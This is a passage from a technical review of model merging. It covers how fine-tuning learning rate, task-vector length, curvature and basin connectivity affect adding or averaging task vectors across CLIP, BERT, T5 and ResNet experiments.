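Ilharco and colleagues tested learning rates from about 1e-5 to 1e-3 on a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, using two tasks, MNIST and EuroSAT (a set of satellite images). At each rate, they fine-tuned one expert per task and compared the two experts' average accuracy with that of a single model made by adding the two task vectors.

Both accuracies fell as the learning rate rose, but the merged model's fell faster. The paper's discussion doesn't give the size of the gap. It notes that the result agrees with the barriers Wortsman and colleagues had found at high learning rates, and the paper bases its warning about large learning rates on this result.

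Ilharco and colleagues also suggested that high learning rates might explain their uneven results with language models. They tried to improve T5 models on four text tasks by adding task vectors from 427 models that other people had published. Choosing the best vector for each task raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6, but results varied between models. They had no control over how others had trained the 427 models, so the explanation remains a guess.

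The CLIP experiment supports the weak form of the claim. For this pair of tasks, some learning rates left the experts usable but did more damage to the merged model, so anyone who looked only at the experts would have underestimated the problem.

Why the merged model got worse is much less clear, because raising the learning rate changed several things at once. First, the experts were most accurate at the lowest rates, and less accurate experts would lower the merged model's accuracy even without interference. Their lower accuracy cannot easily explain the whole drop, since the merged model lost more than they did, but training at too high a rate may have damaged them in ways that show up fully only after merging.

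Some evidence also suggests that the learning rate that suits merging is usually the one people would choose anyway. *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning* (2024) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on six tasks at 1e-4, 1e-5 and 1e-6 and selected the best setting for each expert by validation accuracy. The selected rate was 1e-5 for five tasks and 1e-4 for the sixth, so for most of these tasks, caution about merging would not have changed the choice.

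The second change is that weights can move farther from their starting values. For the 2,000-step schedule described earlier, the limit on how far Adam can move a weight grows from about 0.01 at a peak rate of 1e-5 to about 1 at 1e-3. In practice, a higher rate does give longer task vectors. *DisTaC* (2025) produces unusually long task vectors for its experiments by fine-tuning at 1e-4 instead of 1e-5 for the same 2,000 steps.

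However, if a higher rate doubled a task vector's length without changing its direction, halving the scaling coefficient λ would undo the effect. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ on held-out data in all their experiments, and merged accuracy still fell with high learning rates. So the high rate probably also changed the direction of the task vectors, or produced fine-tuned models that lost accuracy on their own tasks when their task vectors were scaled down.

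Another of their results supports the same conclusion. They tested whether subtracting a task vector makes CLIP ViT-B/32 forget the task, and compared this with subtracting a random vector that had the same length in every layer. Subtracting the task vectors cut average accuracy on the eight tasks from 48.3% to 24.0%, whereas the random vectors cut it only to 45.7%. Since the lengths were equal, most of the drop came from the task vectors' direction, though this experiment did not test merging.

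Ilharco and colleagues did not match the experts' quality across learning rates or compare task vectors of equal length, so their experiment cannot separate these effects. They also used only two tasks. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 that varied the learning rate more systematically produced conflicting results.

### Task vectors from early in training

Ilharco and colleagues also computed task vectors from weights saved at intermediate points during fine-tuning on MNIST and EuroSAT. For each task, the intermediate vectors soon pointed in almost the same direction as the final one. When they added the intermediate vectors from the two tasks, the merged model's accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred of the 2,000 fine-tuning steps.

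*On Task Vectors and Gradients* offers one reason to expect this. Under plain gradient descent, the task vector approximately matches the negative gradient even over several epochs, not just after the first step. If the first gradients already point in a useful direction, later steps mostly extend the vector. CLIP's fine-tuning uses AdamW and small batches, so this result does not strictly apply, but the observed behaviour is similar.

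Stopping early limits how far the weights can move, even with the same peak learning rate. After 300 steps of the usual schedule, a weight can have moved by at most about 0.002, a fifth of the maximum for the full run. If merged accuracy has already levelled off by then, most of the distance the experts' weights could move in a full run adds little to the merged model.

The extra distance may not be harmful, since accuracy levelled off without falling. MNIST and EuroSAT are fairly easy tasks, with ten classes each, and harder tasks may need longer training. Ilharco and colleagues presented early stopping mainly as a way to save computation, though experiments in 2025 found that longer training can improve single models but make their merges worse.

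## Why small weight changes should combine: the argument in equations

When Ilharco and colleagues raised the learning rate, their merged models lost accuracy faster than the experts did, but the experiment could not separate the possible causes. The usual explanation is that short task vectors barely interfere with one another. We can write this explanation as a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its value, slope and curvature there. The equations show which assumptions the explanation needs.

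### The loss near an expert

The merged model lies at some offset from the expert for task k:

dₖ = θ(λ) − θₖ = (λₖ − 1)τₖ + v, where v = Σ λⱼτⱼ over the other tasks

The first part is the share of the expert's own task vector that merging removes, and v is what the other tasks add. When every λ is 1, the first part is zero and the offset is the sum of the other task vectors.

The loss of the merged model on task k is then

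Lₖ(θₖ + dₖ) = Lₖ(θₖ) + ∇Lₖ(θₖ)ᵀdₖ + ½dₖᵀHₖdₖ + remainder

where the Hessian Hₖ contains the second derivatives of the loss at the expert. If training has reached a minimum, the gradient is zero. If the offset is also small, the remainder is negligible, and the excess loss is about half of dₖᵀHₖdₖ. Halving every task vector cuts this to a quarter, which is the core of the case for small weight changes.

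Moayedikia turns the approximation into a bound. Suppose the gradient at the expert has length at most g, and the Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance. Then

Lₖ(θ(λ)) − Lₖ(θₖ) ≤ ½Ωₖ + g‖dₖ‖ + (ρ/6)‖dₖ‖³, with Ωₖ = dₖᵀHₖdₖ

If the right-hand side is at most ε for every task, the task vectors are composable to within ε (ε-composable). If the loss is exactly quadratic and the expert is at the minimum, the last two terms vanish and the bound becomes an equality. The task vectors are then ε-composable if and only if every Ωₖ is at most 2ε.

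The three terms grow with the first, second and third powers of the distance, so a different one dominates at each scale. In Moayedikia's illustration, g is 0.15, Ωₖ is 0.8‖dₖ‖² and ρ is 1.2. With these values, the gradient term is largest at distances below 0.375, the curvature term between 0.375 and 2, and the cubic term beyond 2. The usual explanation covers the middle range. The constants are invented, and only the order in which the terms dominate carries over to real networks.

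The curvature term has three parts of its own:

| Part of Ωₖ | Formula | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | vᵀHₖv | Whenever the other task vectors point in directions to which task k is sensitive |
| Alignment | 2(λₖ − 1)τₖᵀHₖv | Only if λₖ differs from 1; it can be negative |
| Shrinkage | (λₖ − 1)²τₖᵀHₖτₖ | Only if λₖ differs from 1 |

The expansion starts from the expert, although every task vector starts from θ₀. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, tested how much the starting point matters. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on six image tasks and added one task's vector, scaled by 0.2, to another task's expert. They then used the slope of the logits along the added vector to predict how the expert's logits would change. The predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of 0.949 when they took the slope at the expert, but 0.122 when they took it at θ₀.

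Slopes taken at random points as far from the expert as θ₀ gave a similarity of 0.945, so distance alone does not explain the difference. The prediction got worse mainly as the point moved back along the expert's own task vector. Hidekel and Raviv also found that the slopes turned by more than 45 degrees within about twenty fine-tuning steps. The angle levelled off by step 50, when the weights had covered about a fifth of their final displacement. Even a small displacement can therefore change how a network responds to another task vector. The gap was smaller in pilot tests on language models. For Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned through a small set of added weights, the similarity was about 0.97 at the expert and 0.53 at θ₀.

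### Two tasks and two weights

An invented model with only two weights, x and y, is enough to show how merging can fail. Let the losses be

L₁ = 5(x − 1)² and L₂ = 5(y − 1)²

and let the pre-trained model be at (0, 0), where both losses are 5. Task 1 depends only on x, so its expert can stop at any point (1, a). Task 2's expert can likewise stop at any point (b, 1). The numbers a and b are drift, movement that costs the expert's own task nothing.

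Adding both task vectors puts the merged model at (1 + b, 1 + a), where the task 1 loss is 5b². Averaging the experts instead puts x at (1 + b)/2, where the task 1 loss is 5(b − 1)²/4.

| Drift b of task 2's expert | Task 1's loss after adding | Task 1's loss after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.25 | 2.81 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |

Each loss is a single straight valley, and for any a and b there is no barrier between the experts on either task, so by the usual test they share a basin. But at b = 1, adding the task vectors removes everything learned on task 1. The test doesn't detect this because it only checks the line between the experts, and the full sum is not on that line. Even on the line, the test compares the merged model's loss with an interpolation of the two experts' losses. With no drift, that interpolation is 2.5 at the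 midpoint on task 1, so a loss of 1.25 there counts as no barrier, although task 1's own expert has a loss of zero.

The direction of task 2's vector matters as well as its length. The length is the same at b = 0.5 and b = −0.5, but task 1's loss after averaging is nine times higher at b = −0.5. Averaging halves task 1's progress along x, and positive drift in task 2's expert restores some of it. In the formula for Ω₁, the shrinkage part is 2.5, the overlap part is 2.5b² and the alignment part is −5b, which is negative when the drift helps.

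Drift helps an average only if it tends to go in the direction that lowers the loss. If b were equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, task 1's expected loss after averaging would be 1.56, higher than the 1.25 without drift.

Tuning a shared scaling coefficient λ can correct an overshoot common to all tasks, but not drifts in opposite directions. If a and b are both 0.5, setting λ to 2/3 for both task vectors puts the merged model at (1, 1), where both losses are zero. If a is −0.5 and b is 0.5, the total loss is lowest when λ is 0.8, which puts the merged model at (1.2, 0.4), with losses of 0.2 and 1.8.

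With no drift, the two experts change different weights, so adding their task vectors is harmless. But this works only because task 1's loss doesn't depend on y. If the loss were 5(x + 0.5y − 1)², an expert at (1, 0) would still have zero loss, but adding the vector (0, 1) would raise it to 1.25. Something similar seems to happen in real models. *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024) reports that fine-tuning eight tasks on non-overlapping sets of weights did not help when the task vectors were added.

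The same reasoning applies to angles. Moayedikia constructs two task vectors at right angles that fail to compose because one points in a steep direction, and two parallel ones that compose because their shared direction is nearly flat. The near-right angles that Ilharco and colleagues found between task vectors are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good merge. In Hidekel and Raviv's experiments, the cosine between task vectors correlated only weakly with the drop in accuracy (0.12, when they added 40% of the second vector), while their slope-based forecast correlated strongly with it (0.75).

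Ordinary fine-tuning does not hold the drift at zero. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) notes that such training rewards performance on the expert's own task without explicitly limiting the expert's effect on inputs from other tasks. In the paper's experiments, gradually adding the other tasks' vectors to an expert could substantially impair it.

### From a low learning rate to low interference

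The case for a low learning rate requires that a low rate keep the displacement small and that a small displacement keep interference low.

For the first link, *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning* writes the task vector under gradient descent as the sum of all the steps:

τ = −Σ ηₜgₜ, and therefore ‖τ‖ ≤ Σ ηₜ‖gₜ‖

where gₜ is the gradient estimate at step t. With the same number of steps and gradients of similar size, a lower rate gives a shorter task vector. The tenfold higher rate in *DisTaC* made CLIP's task vectors five to seven times longer.

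The link weakens if training continues until the expert has learned its task. In the two-weight example, task 1's expert has to move x from 0 to 1 at any learning rate, so a lower rate can reduce only the drift.

Suppose random batches push b up or down by about ησ at each step, where σ is the size of the noise, and nothing pulls it back because task 2's loss is flat in that direction. After T steps, the typical drift is ησ√T. If we increase T as we lower η, keeping ηT fixed at S, the drift is σ√(ηS). Training at a quarter of the learning rate for four times as many steps then halves the drift, with the same progress on the task. This may be the best argument for a low rate, since it does not depend on the experts learning less.

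Real gradient noise may not behave this way. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) notes that noise can keep the weights moving near a connected set of minima, which would allow drift to build up. But *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found that, in multi-layer networks without non-linear functions, the noise affecting a pattern disappears once the network has fully learned it, unless the labels are noisy. If fine-tuning works similarly, much of the drift would stop once the expert fits its data.

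The second link depends on curvature. If h is the largest curvature in any direction, then

dᵀHd ≤ h‖d‖²

*Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a closely related expansion to argue for fine-tuning methods that reduce h. The bound is a worst case. In the two-weight example, most of task 2's vector points along y, where task 1's loss is flat, and only the small part along x raises that loss.

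The learning rate can also change h. Along a direction with curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 2, the distance grows at every step, so gradient descent cannot settle there. In the example, h is 10, so any rate above 0.2 diverges. A higher rate therefore rules out sharper minima. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* notes that gradient descent on the full dataset at a fixed rate often hovers where the largest curvature is just above 2/η.

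In that regime, halving the learning rate doubles h. If the offset also halves, the bound on dᵀHd falls to half its value rather than a quarter. If the offset stays the same because the experts train until they fit equally well, the bound doubles.

Gradient noise may have a similar effect. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), the strength of the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, and stronger noise let training move between valleys for longer and reach flatter solutions. A higher learning rate could therefore both lengthen the offset and reduce the curvature, and the expansion doesn't determine which effect is larger. A short fine-tuning run with Adam may also end before the curvature can adjust.

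*DisTaC* provides some direct evidence that length matters. When it combined seven CLIP experts trained at 1e-5 with one trained at 1e-4, adding the task vectors kept 71.8% of the experts' accuracy, down from 78.0% when all eight were trained at 1e-5. *DisTaC* then shrank the 1e-4 expert's longer vector to the average length of the others and briefly trained the shortened model to imitate the original expert. After this, the merged model kept 78.2%. This supports shortening a vector that is much longer than the rest, but it doesn't show that shortening them all would help.

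In another test, *DisTaC* kept the learning rate unchanged and used label smoothing, which trains a model to give the correct class slightly less than full probability. The merged model kept only 58.3% of the experts' accuracy. Label smoothing puts the expert at the minimum of a different loss, so the gradient of the ordinary loss there is not zero. *DisTaC* attributes the drop in accuracy to the resulting first-order term, which small steps do not remove.

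Undertraining also leaves a nonzero gradient. Suppose task 1's expert stops at x = 0.8, where its loss is 0.2. Adding a task vector with b = −0.2 raises the loss by 0.6, to 0.8. The gradient term contributes 0.4 of that increase and the curvature term contributes 0.2. If b = +0.2 instead, the merged model reaches x = 1 and has a lower loss than the expert.

Merging experts that have not moved from θ₀ does not raise either loss, but both losses stay at 5. Comparing the merged model with the best joint model for all the tasks avoids rewarding such experts. For convex losses, the worst-case bound in *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning* includes terms that grow with the distance from θ₀ to that joint optimum and do not shrink with more training steps. On this view, good pre-training helps because it shortens the distance the experts have to cover, which stopping their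 training early does not do.

### Moayedikia's experiments

Moayedikia first tested the expansion on a classifier with 15 weights, small enough to compute every Hessian exactly. The experiment used 20 random problems with two tasks each. For each task, Moayedikia trained the expert to its exact minimum, added a multiple s of the other task's vector, and compared the true rise in loss with ½Ω.

| Multiple s of the other task vector | Median error of ½Ω |
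|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9% |
| 0.25 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 13.6% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 38% |

The full bound held in all 40 cases, but at s = 1 it was typically 1.8 times the true rise. The curvature term therefore estimates the effect of small additions well but that of a full merge only roughly, even for this very simple model. Hidekel and Raviv found a similar limit with CLIP. For full merges, a prediction from one slope at the expert had a cosine similarity of 0.67 to 0.79 with the actual change, depending on the merging method. Using two slopes along the path raised this to between 0.96 and 0.99.

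Moayedikia then tried to keep task vectors small with a penalty on displacement instead of a low learning rate:

Jₖ(θ) = Lₖ(θ) + (μ/2)(θ − θ₀)ᵀS(θ − θ₀)

Here μ sets the strength of the penalty, and S estimates the curvature of the pre-trained model's loss. Training starts at θ₀, where the penalty is zero. If it ends with J no higher than at the start, rearranging gives

τₖᵀSτₖ ≤ (2/μ)[Lₖ(θ₀) − Lₖ(θₖ)]

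How far an expert can move, as measured by S, is therefore limited by how much it has reduced its loss. Moayedikia proves that if no task's curvature in any direction exceeds c times that of S, this also limits Ω, with a bound proportional to c/μ.

This guarantee is weakest in flat directions. If a task becomes sensitive to a direction in which the pre-trained model was nearly flat, c can be very large. If S is exactly zero there, no finite c exists. In the small classifier, c was between 2.4 and 5.4, but the limit on Ω was still 17 to 220 times too high.

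The penalty also makes the gradient of the task's own loss nonzero at the minimum of J, where it equals −μSτₖ. As μ grows, the task vectors shrink roughly as 1/μ, so the first-order term shrinks as 1/μ and the curvature term Ω as 1/μ². The first-order term should therefore dominate under a strong penalty, and in the experiment it did. At μ = 0.14, the first-order term was 0.025 and the curvature term was 0.180. The first-order term became the larger of the two between μ = 0.4 and μ = 1, and was more than 200 times larger at μ = 60.

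The penalty barely improved the merged model. The pre-trained model had a loss of 1.234 on the two tasks together, and a model trained jointly on both had 0.911. Averaging the unpenalised experts already gave 0.928, and the best penalty lowered this only to 0.923. When μ rose above about 0.4, the merged model got worse again, even though interference kept falling. The gap between the merged model and the expert on one of the tasks narrowed from 0.187 at μ = 0.05 to 0.011 at μ = 60, because the experts were learning less.

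Moayedikia also replaced S with the identity matrix, which penalises movement equally in every direction. At the same own-task loss, the curvature-guided penalty gave a better merged model in 20 of 24 problems. Its average advantage ranged from 0.001 to 0.012, depending on how closely the tasks resembled the pre-training data. The theory does not predict which penalty gives the better merged model, because the same theorem covers both.

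The last experiment used BERT-base on four language tasks. Moayedikia merged five pairs of experts with four methods, at merge weights of 0.5 and 1, and repeated everything with three random seeds. Moayedikia used two quantities to predict how much each merge would raise validation loss. One was Ω, with the curvature estimated from Adam's running average of squared gradients, and the other was the plain squared length of the offset d. The table gives the average rank correlation between each predictor and the actual rise.

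| Merges compared | Ω | Squared length of d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Merge weight 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Merge weight 1 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The plain length did better in every seed. Neither predictor was strong, and much of the correlation for Ω came from the difference between the two merge weights. On average, loss fell by 0.01 at a weight of 0.5 and rose by 0.70 at a weight of 1. In 73 of the 240 evaluations, the merged model had a lower validation loss than the expert. The curvature term can't predict this, because this estimate of it is never negative. Moayedikia also tried the penalty on BERT, but it was too weak to change the squared length of any task vector by more than 0.5%, so the penalty remains untested at this scale.

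The true curvature could still matter despite this result, because Adam's statistic may be a poor substitute for the Hessian. Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with a crude estimate in *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*. When they merged eight CLIP ViT-B/32 experts and weighted each parameter by its own estimated curvature, average accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 65.3% for plain averaging. They then projected the same estimate onto a small set of directions taken from the task vectors, which captures how parameters act together. Accuracy rose to 83.3%, but merging in those directions without curvature information had already reached 82.2%.

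## 2022–2023: what happens when fine-tuning leaves the basin

The equations in the previous section describe the loss near an expert, where small offsets raise it only slightly. They are not reliable for a model that fine-tuning has moved out of the pre-training basin. Some of the best evidence about such models comes from work on ensembles, which gain most when their members make different mistakes. Models in one basin tend to make similar mistakes, so there is a good reason to fine-tune ensemble members out of it.

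### Ensembles from one checkpoint and from several

Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, compared two ways of building an ensemble of five ResNet-50s. The first fine-tunes five copies of one pre-trained model. The second takes more compute because it fine-tunes five models that were each pre-trained separately from different random weights. All the models were pre-trained on ImageNet, either with its labels (supervised) or without them (self-supervised). The target tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN-397, a scene dataset with 397 classes. For each task, they chose the learning rate, number of epochs and weight decay that gave the best single models.

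Ensembles from five checkpoints beat ensembles from one in every case. With supervised pre-training, using five instead of one raised accuracy from 85.65% to 86.82% on CIFAR-100 and from 62.23% to 64.65% on SUN-397. On CIFAR-10, where every ensemble was above 97%, the gap was only 0.17 points.

The single models had the same average accuracy either way, so the gap must come from how much they disagree. To measure this, Sadrtdinov and colleagues computed the following for each pair of models and averaged the results:

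diversity = 100 × (share of test images on which the predictions differ) / (larger of the two error rates)

On CIFAR-100 with supervised pre-training, diversity was 60 with one checkpoint and 83 with five. The models had error rates of about 15.5%, so two models disagreed on roughly 9% of the images with one checkpoint and 13% with five.

They also found no significant barrier along the straight lines between models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, in line with Neyshabur and colleagues. It remained unclear whether training more aggressively from a single checkpoint could produce models as diverse as those fine-tuned from five.

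### Raising the learning rate in cycles

A snapshot ensemble collects several models from one long training run. At the start of each cycle, the learning rate jumps to a peak, which can push the network out of its current basin. The rate then falls along half a cosine wave so that the network settles. The network at the end of the cycle is added to the ensemble, and the next cycle starts from it. When training starts from random weights, such methods usually produce better ensembles if they reach several basins than if they stay in one.

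Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tuned the first model in the ordinary way and then ran four cycles, varying the peak rate and the length of the cycles. They examined a low setting, a high setting, and the medium setting that gave the best ensemble. The table shows CIFAR-100 with self-supervised pre-training, where ordinary fine-tuning took 25 epochs at a rate of 0.05. (These rates are for ordinary gradient descent, not Adam.)

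| Ensemble of five | Peak rate per cycle | Epochs per cycle | Mean accuracy of single models | Diversity | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots, low | 0.0125 | 25 | 85.87% | 47 | 86.57% |
| Snapshots, medium | 0.1 | 12 | 85.27% | 72 | 87.11% |
| Snapshots, high | 0.2 | 100 | 82.52% | 81 | 85.60% |
| Separate runs, one checkpoint | – | – | 85.96% | 66 | 87.33% |
| Separate runs, five checkpoints | – | – | 85.96% | 80 | 88.10% |

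At the low setting, the snapshots were too similar for ensembling to help much. At the high setting, they were as diverse as models from five checkpoints, but each was so much worse that the ensemble of five did slightly worse than the average single model from ordinary fine-tuning.

The models left the basin only at the high setting. A barrier appeared there on the line between the first and fifth models, but not at the medium setting. At the high setting, test accuracy fell with every cycle, while training accuracy rose or stayed at its maximum. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that the further the models moved from the checkpoint, the more they overfitted the new task and lost the benefit of pre-training.

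### StarSSE

In a snapshot ensemble, the fifth model has been through four aggressive cycles in a row. Sadrtdinov and colleagues proposed a variant, StarSSE, that avoids this build-up:

1. Fine-tune one model from the checkpoint at the ordinary learning rate.
2. Make four copies of the fine-tuned model.
3. Train each copy separately for one cycle, with a higher peak rate.
4. Combine the first model with the four new ones.

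The first model is at the centre of a star and the others are at the ends of its rays. Each ray is only one cycle long, so adding models does not take any of them further from the checkpoint. The high rate is also used only after the first run has found a region that suits the task, whereas ordinary fine-tuning at that rate would have to find the region and explore it at the same time.

| StarSSE, same task | Peak rate | Epochs | Mean accuracy of single models | Diversity | Ensemble accuracy |
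|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0125 | 25 | 85.95% | 39 | 86.41% |
| Best | 0.2 | 12 | 85.79% | 72 | 87.63% |
| High | 0.2 | 100 | 83.65% | 82 | 86.20% |

The best and the high settings have the same peak learning rate, four times that of ordinary fine-tuning. Twelve epochs at that peak barely lowered the single models' scores, but a hundred epochs lowered them by more than two points. So nobody could have predicted from the peak rate alone which of these runs was safe.

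Another experiment separates the rate from the displacement more directly. Sadrtdinov and colleagues repeated the high snapshot setting, with the same rate and the same number of epochs, but added a penalty on the squared distance from the first fine-tuned model. The mean accuracy of the single models rose from 82.52% to 85.65%, and that of the ensemble from 85.60% to 87.26%. Most of the damage therefore came from where the models ended up, and a high rate did little harm once something else held them in place. (They chose the strength of the penalty on the test set, which flatters the result a little.)

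A penalty on distance from the pre-trained weights, scaled by how much each weight mattered to the pre-training task, barely helped. With it, the high-setting ensemble reached 85.69%. The strongest penalty tested worked best, so a stronger one might have helped more.

The CLIP experiment is a cleaner test of the learning rate. For ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, Sadrtdinov and colleagues used the best settings from the model soups work, 11 epochs with AdamW at 1.23e-5. The best cycles peaked at twice that rate, about 2.5e-5, and the high ones at six times, about 7.4e-5, with the same number of epochs. Results were worse at the higher peak, though StarSSE declined less than snapshots. These results are consistent with the soups work, where pairs of CLIP models were connected when fine-tuned at 3e-5 but had a high barrier between them at 1e-4.

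Across six combinations of ResNet-50 pre-training and target task, StarSSE beat the ordinary ensemble from one checkpoint in five and lost to the ensemble from five checkpoints in all six. It closed the largest share of the gap between them, about four-fifths, on SUN-397 with supervised pre-training, where it reached 64.20% against 64.65% for the five-checkpoint ensemble. A weak baseline may explain part of that success, because the ordinary learning rate there was the lowest in the search. Sadrtdinov and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that settings chosen for the best single model may not give the best ensemble.

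Chest X-rays were an exception. Five checkpoints gave hardly more diversity than one (44 against 42 with supervised pre-training), and StarSSE beat both ensembles. StarSSE's individual models were also better, at 53.9% against 51.9%. X-rays look very different from ImageNet photographs, so ordinary fine-tuning may have stopped too early, and the extra cycle may have helped just by adding training.

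It remains unclear whether leaving the basin is itself harmful. Sadrtdinov and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their result. A model may have to stay in the basin to benefit from pre-training, or their methods may have explored the surroundings badly. They suspect the second, because cyclical training follows only the new task's loss and ignores the pre-training loss. A method that also accounted for the pre-training loss might find good models beyond the edge of the basin.

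### Connected models that averaged poorly

Ensembles average predictions, so a barrier between their members does no direct harm. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also averaged the weights of the same models, and that result is more important for merging.

On CIFAR-100, averaging the weights of models fine-tuned separately from one checkpoint gave no improvement over a single model, although an ensemble of five of them gained more than a point. These models had no significant barrier between them, so the usual test would place them in the same basin. The weight average of the best StarSSE models did much better and matched the ensemble of the same models.

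The two findings are compatible because the barrier test only rules out a rise in loss between the models. Two models that each have a loss of 0.20 pass the test if the loss is also 0.20 everywhere on the line between them, but averaging them doesn't reduce the loss. Averaging is useful only if the loss dips between the models.

Maps of accuracy on planes through the weight space suggest how this dip arises. The low-setting models stayed on the same side of the high-accuracy region as the first model, so averaging them barely moved toward the region's centre. The medium-setting models ended up on the opposite side, with better models in between. The high-setting models lay close to the region's border, and accuracy dropped abruptly just beyond them. Averaging them failed because of barriers between them.

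The most cautious fine-tuning setting gave almost no gain from merging, which is evidence against the strong form of the claim. The best averaged models came from models that had moved across the basin without leaving it.

The maps don't show why the separate runs averaged so poorly. The runs' predictions were nearly as diverse as those of the best StarSSE models (66 against 72), so a lack of diversity is unlikely to be the reason. Sadrtdinov and colleagues say the StarSSE models lie in a more convex part of the basin.

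One plausible cause is that StarSSE models share an entire fine-tuning run, including its output layer. Fine-tuning for a new set of classes starts with a random output layer, and separate runs can end up with different ones. If so, sharing the early part of fine-tuning may matter as much for averaging as keeping the learning rate low. This explanation would also agree with Frankle and colleagues' finding that copies of a network connect once they have shared enough training.

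All these merges combined models fine-tuned on the same task. Experts on different tasks cannot share a fine-tuning run in this way, so StarSSE does not directly provide a method for adding task vectors.

### Language models that split at an ordinary learning rate

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* found that language models can end up in different basins even when they are fine-tuned with the same standard settings. The paper examines 100 copies of BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI, a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Every copy used the recommended defaults for BERT, including a learning rate of 2e-5. Only the random seed differed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the output layer.

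The copies fell into two groups, the smaller of which had 12 models. Straight lines connected models within a group well, but lines between the groups usually crossed a barrier.

The groups also differed on sentence pairs that share their main words but where the first does not imply the second, such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". On a set of such pairs, the larger group averaged 30% accuracy and the smaller group 10%. Models in the smaller group appear to ignore word order. The larger group was more sensitive to grammar, but this led to a different mistake, which was to accept as implied any sentence that forms a grammatical part of the first. On ordinary MNLI examples the two groups scored 84.4% and 83.9%, so a standard evaluation would have shown little difference between them.

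To find the groups, the paper uses a stricter measure than the loss barrier. The convexity gap is the largest barrier on any segment of the line, including segments that begin and end partway along it. In an invented example, two models have a loss of 0.20, and the line between them has these losses:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

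The ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.20. But the segment from 0.25 to 0.75 has a bump of 0.09, which the convexity gap measures. This matters for merging because the plain average is at the top of the bump.

Even the stricter measure covers only lines between models. On the planes the paper mapped through three models from the same group, loss rose slightly in the middle of the triangle, where the average of all three lies.

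Models fine-tuned on a second task, recognising duplicate questions, also split into two groups. As training went on, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group, but those near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it. Reordering neurons is unlikely to remove the split, because an alignment method showed that the neurons within each attention head were already aligned. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one model in 48 was separate from the rest.

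If 12 models in 100 are in the other basin, two models picked at random for merging are in different basins about 21% of the time, and about half of all five-model averages mix the two basins. This may partly explain why uniform soups of text models failed in the model soups experiments. The suspected cause there was the wide range of settings, but the models here split between basins even with identical settings.

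The learning rate was a normal one for BERT, which people ordinarily consider safe, but it was not low enough to keep the copies together. The paper did not test lower rates, so one of them might have worked.

Two changes other than the learning rate did reduce the split. The first was to train the output layer alone before training the whole network, which greatly reduced the convexity gaps. Finding the best output layer for a frozen network is a convex problem, so every run should begin full fine-tuning from roughly the same place. The second was to start from RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies formed no clear groups, but the barriers between them were on a similar scale to BERT's, so longer pre-training removed the grouping without making the copies perfectly connected.

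### Connected language models at higher rates

In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) obtained a much more favourable result with T5-base. They varied one setting at a time and measured performance at 24 points on the line between the two resulting models. With full fine-tuning, a model trained at a learning rate of 1e-4 always connected to models trained at 5e-5 and 5e-4. Changing the batch size from 16 to 8 or 32 made no difference either.

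The highest of these rates is five times the rate that produced a high barrier in CLIP. It is also fifty times the 1e-5 that Ilharco and colleagues used for CLIP, and some runs lasted 50,000 steps instead of their 2,000. A safe learning rate for one model is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another, even when both use the same optimizer.

Longer training moved the fine-tuned models farther apart, but they stayed connected. Adapters, small trainable modules added to a frozen network, were less reliably connected. They had 2.38% as many trainable weights as full fine-tuning. Performance often dropped clearly between two adapters that began from different random weights, and in some cases the drop grew with more training. Qin and colleagues suggest that a basin has a border which models eventually cross as they move apart. They also suspect that having more trainable weights helps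 models stay connected, but adapters also differ in starting from random weights, while full fine-tuning starts almost entirely from pre-trained ones.

It is unclear why T5 stayed connected on MNLI when BERT did not. T5 was pre-trained differently, which may be the whole explanation. Qin and colleagues also repeated each comparison only three times, so they could have missed a split. If T5 split in the same proportions as BERT, three random pairs would miss the split about half the time, though all their comparisons together would be less likely to miss it. They also set no numerical threshold for a barrier, and with full fine-tuning they never paired two models that had both been trained at 5e-4.

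Their experiment on pre-training supports the first explanation. They pre-trained a RoBERTa-base model from scratch, saved it at intervals, and fine-tuned two copies of each saved version on MNLI. The drop in accuracy on the line between the two copies shrank as pre-training went on, and was absent in versions pre-trained for more than 6,250 steps. Those 6,250 steps took about 5% of the computation used to pre-train BERT. This result looks more favorable than the RoBERTa result in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, but that paper measured the loss on every segment of the line, and a small rise in loss need not reduce accuracy.

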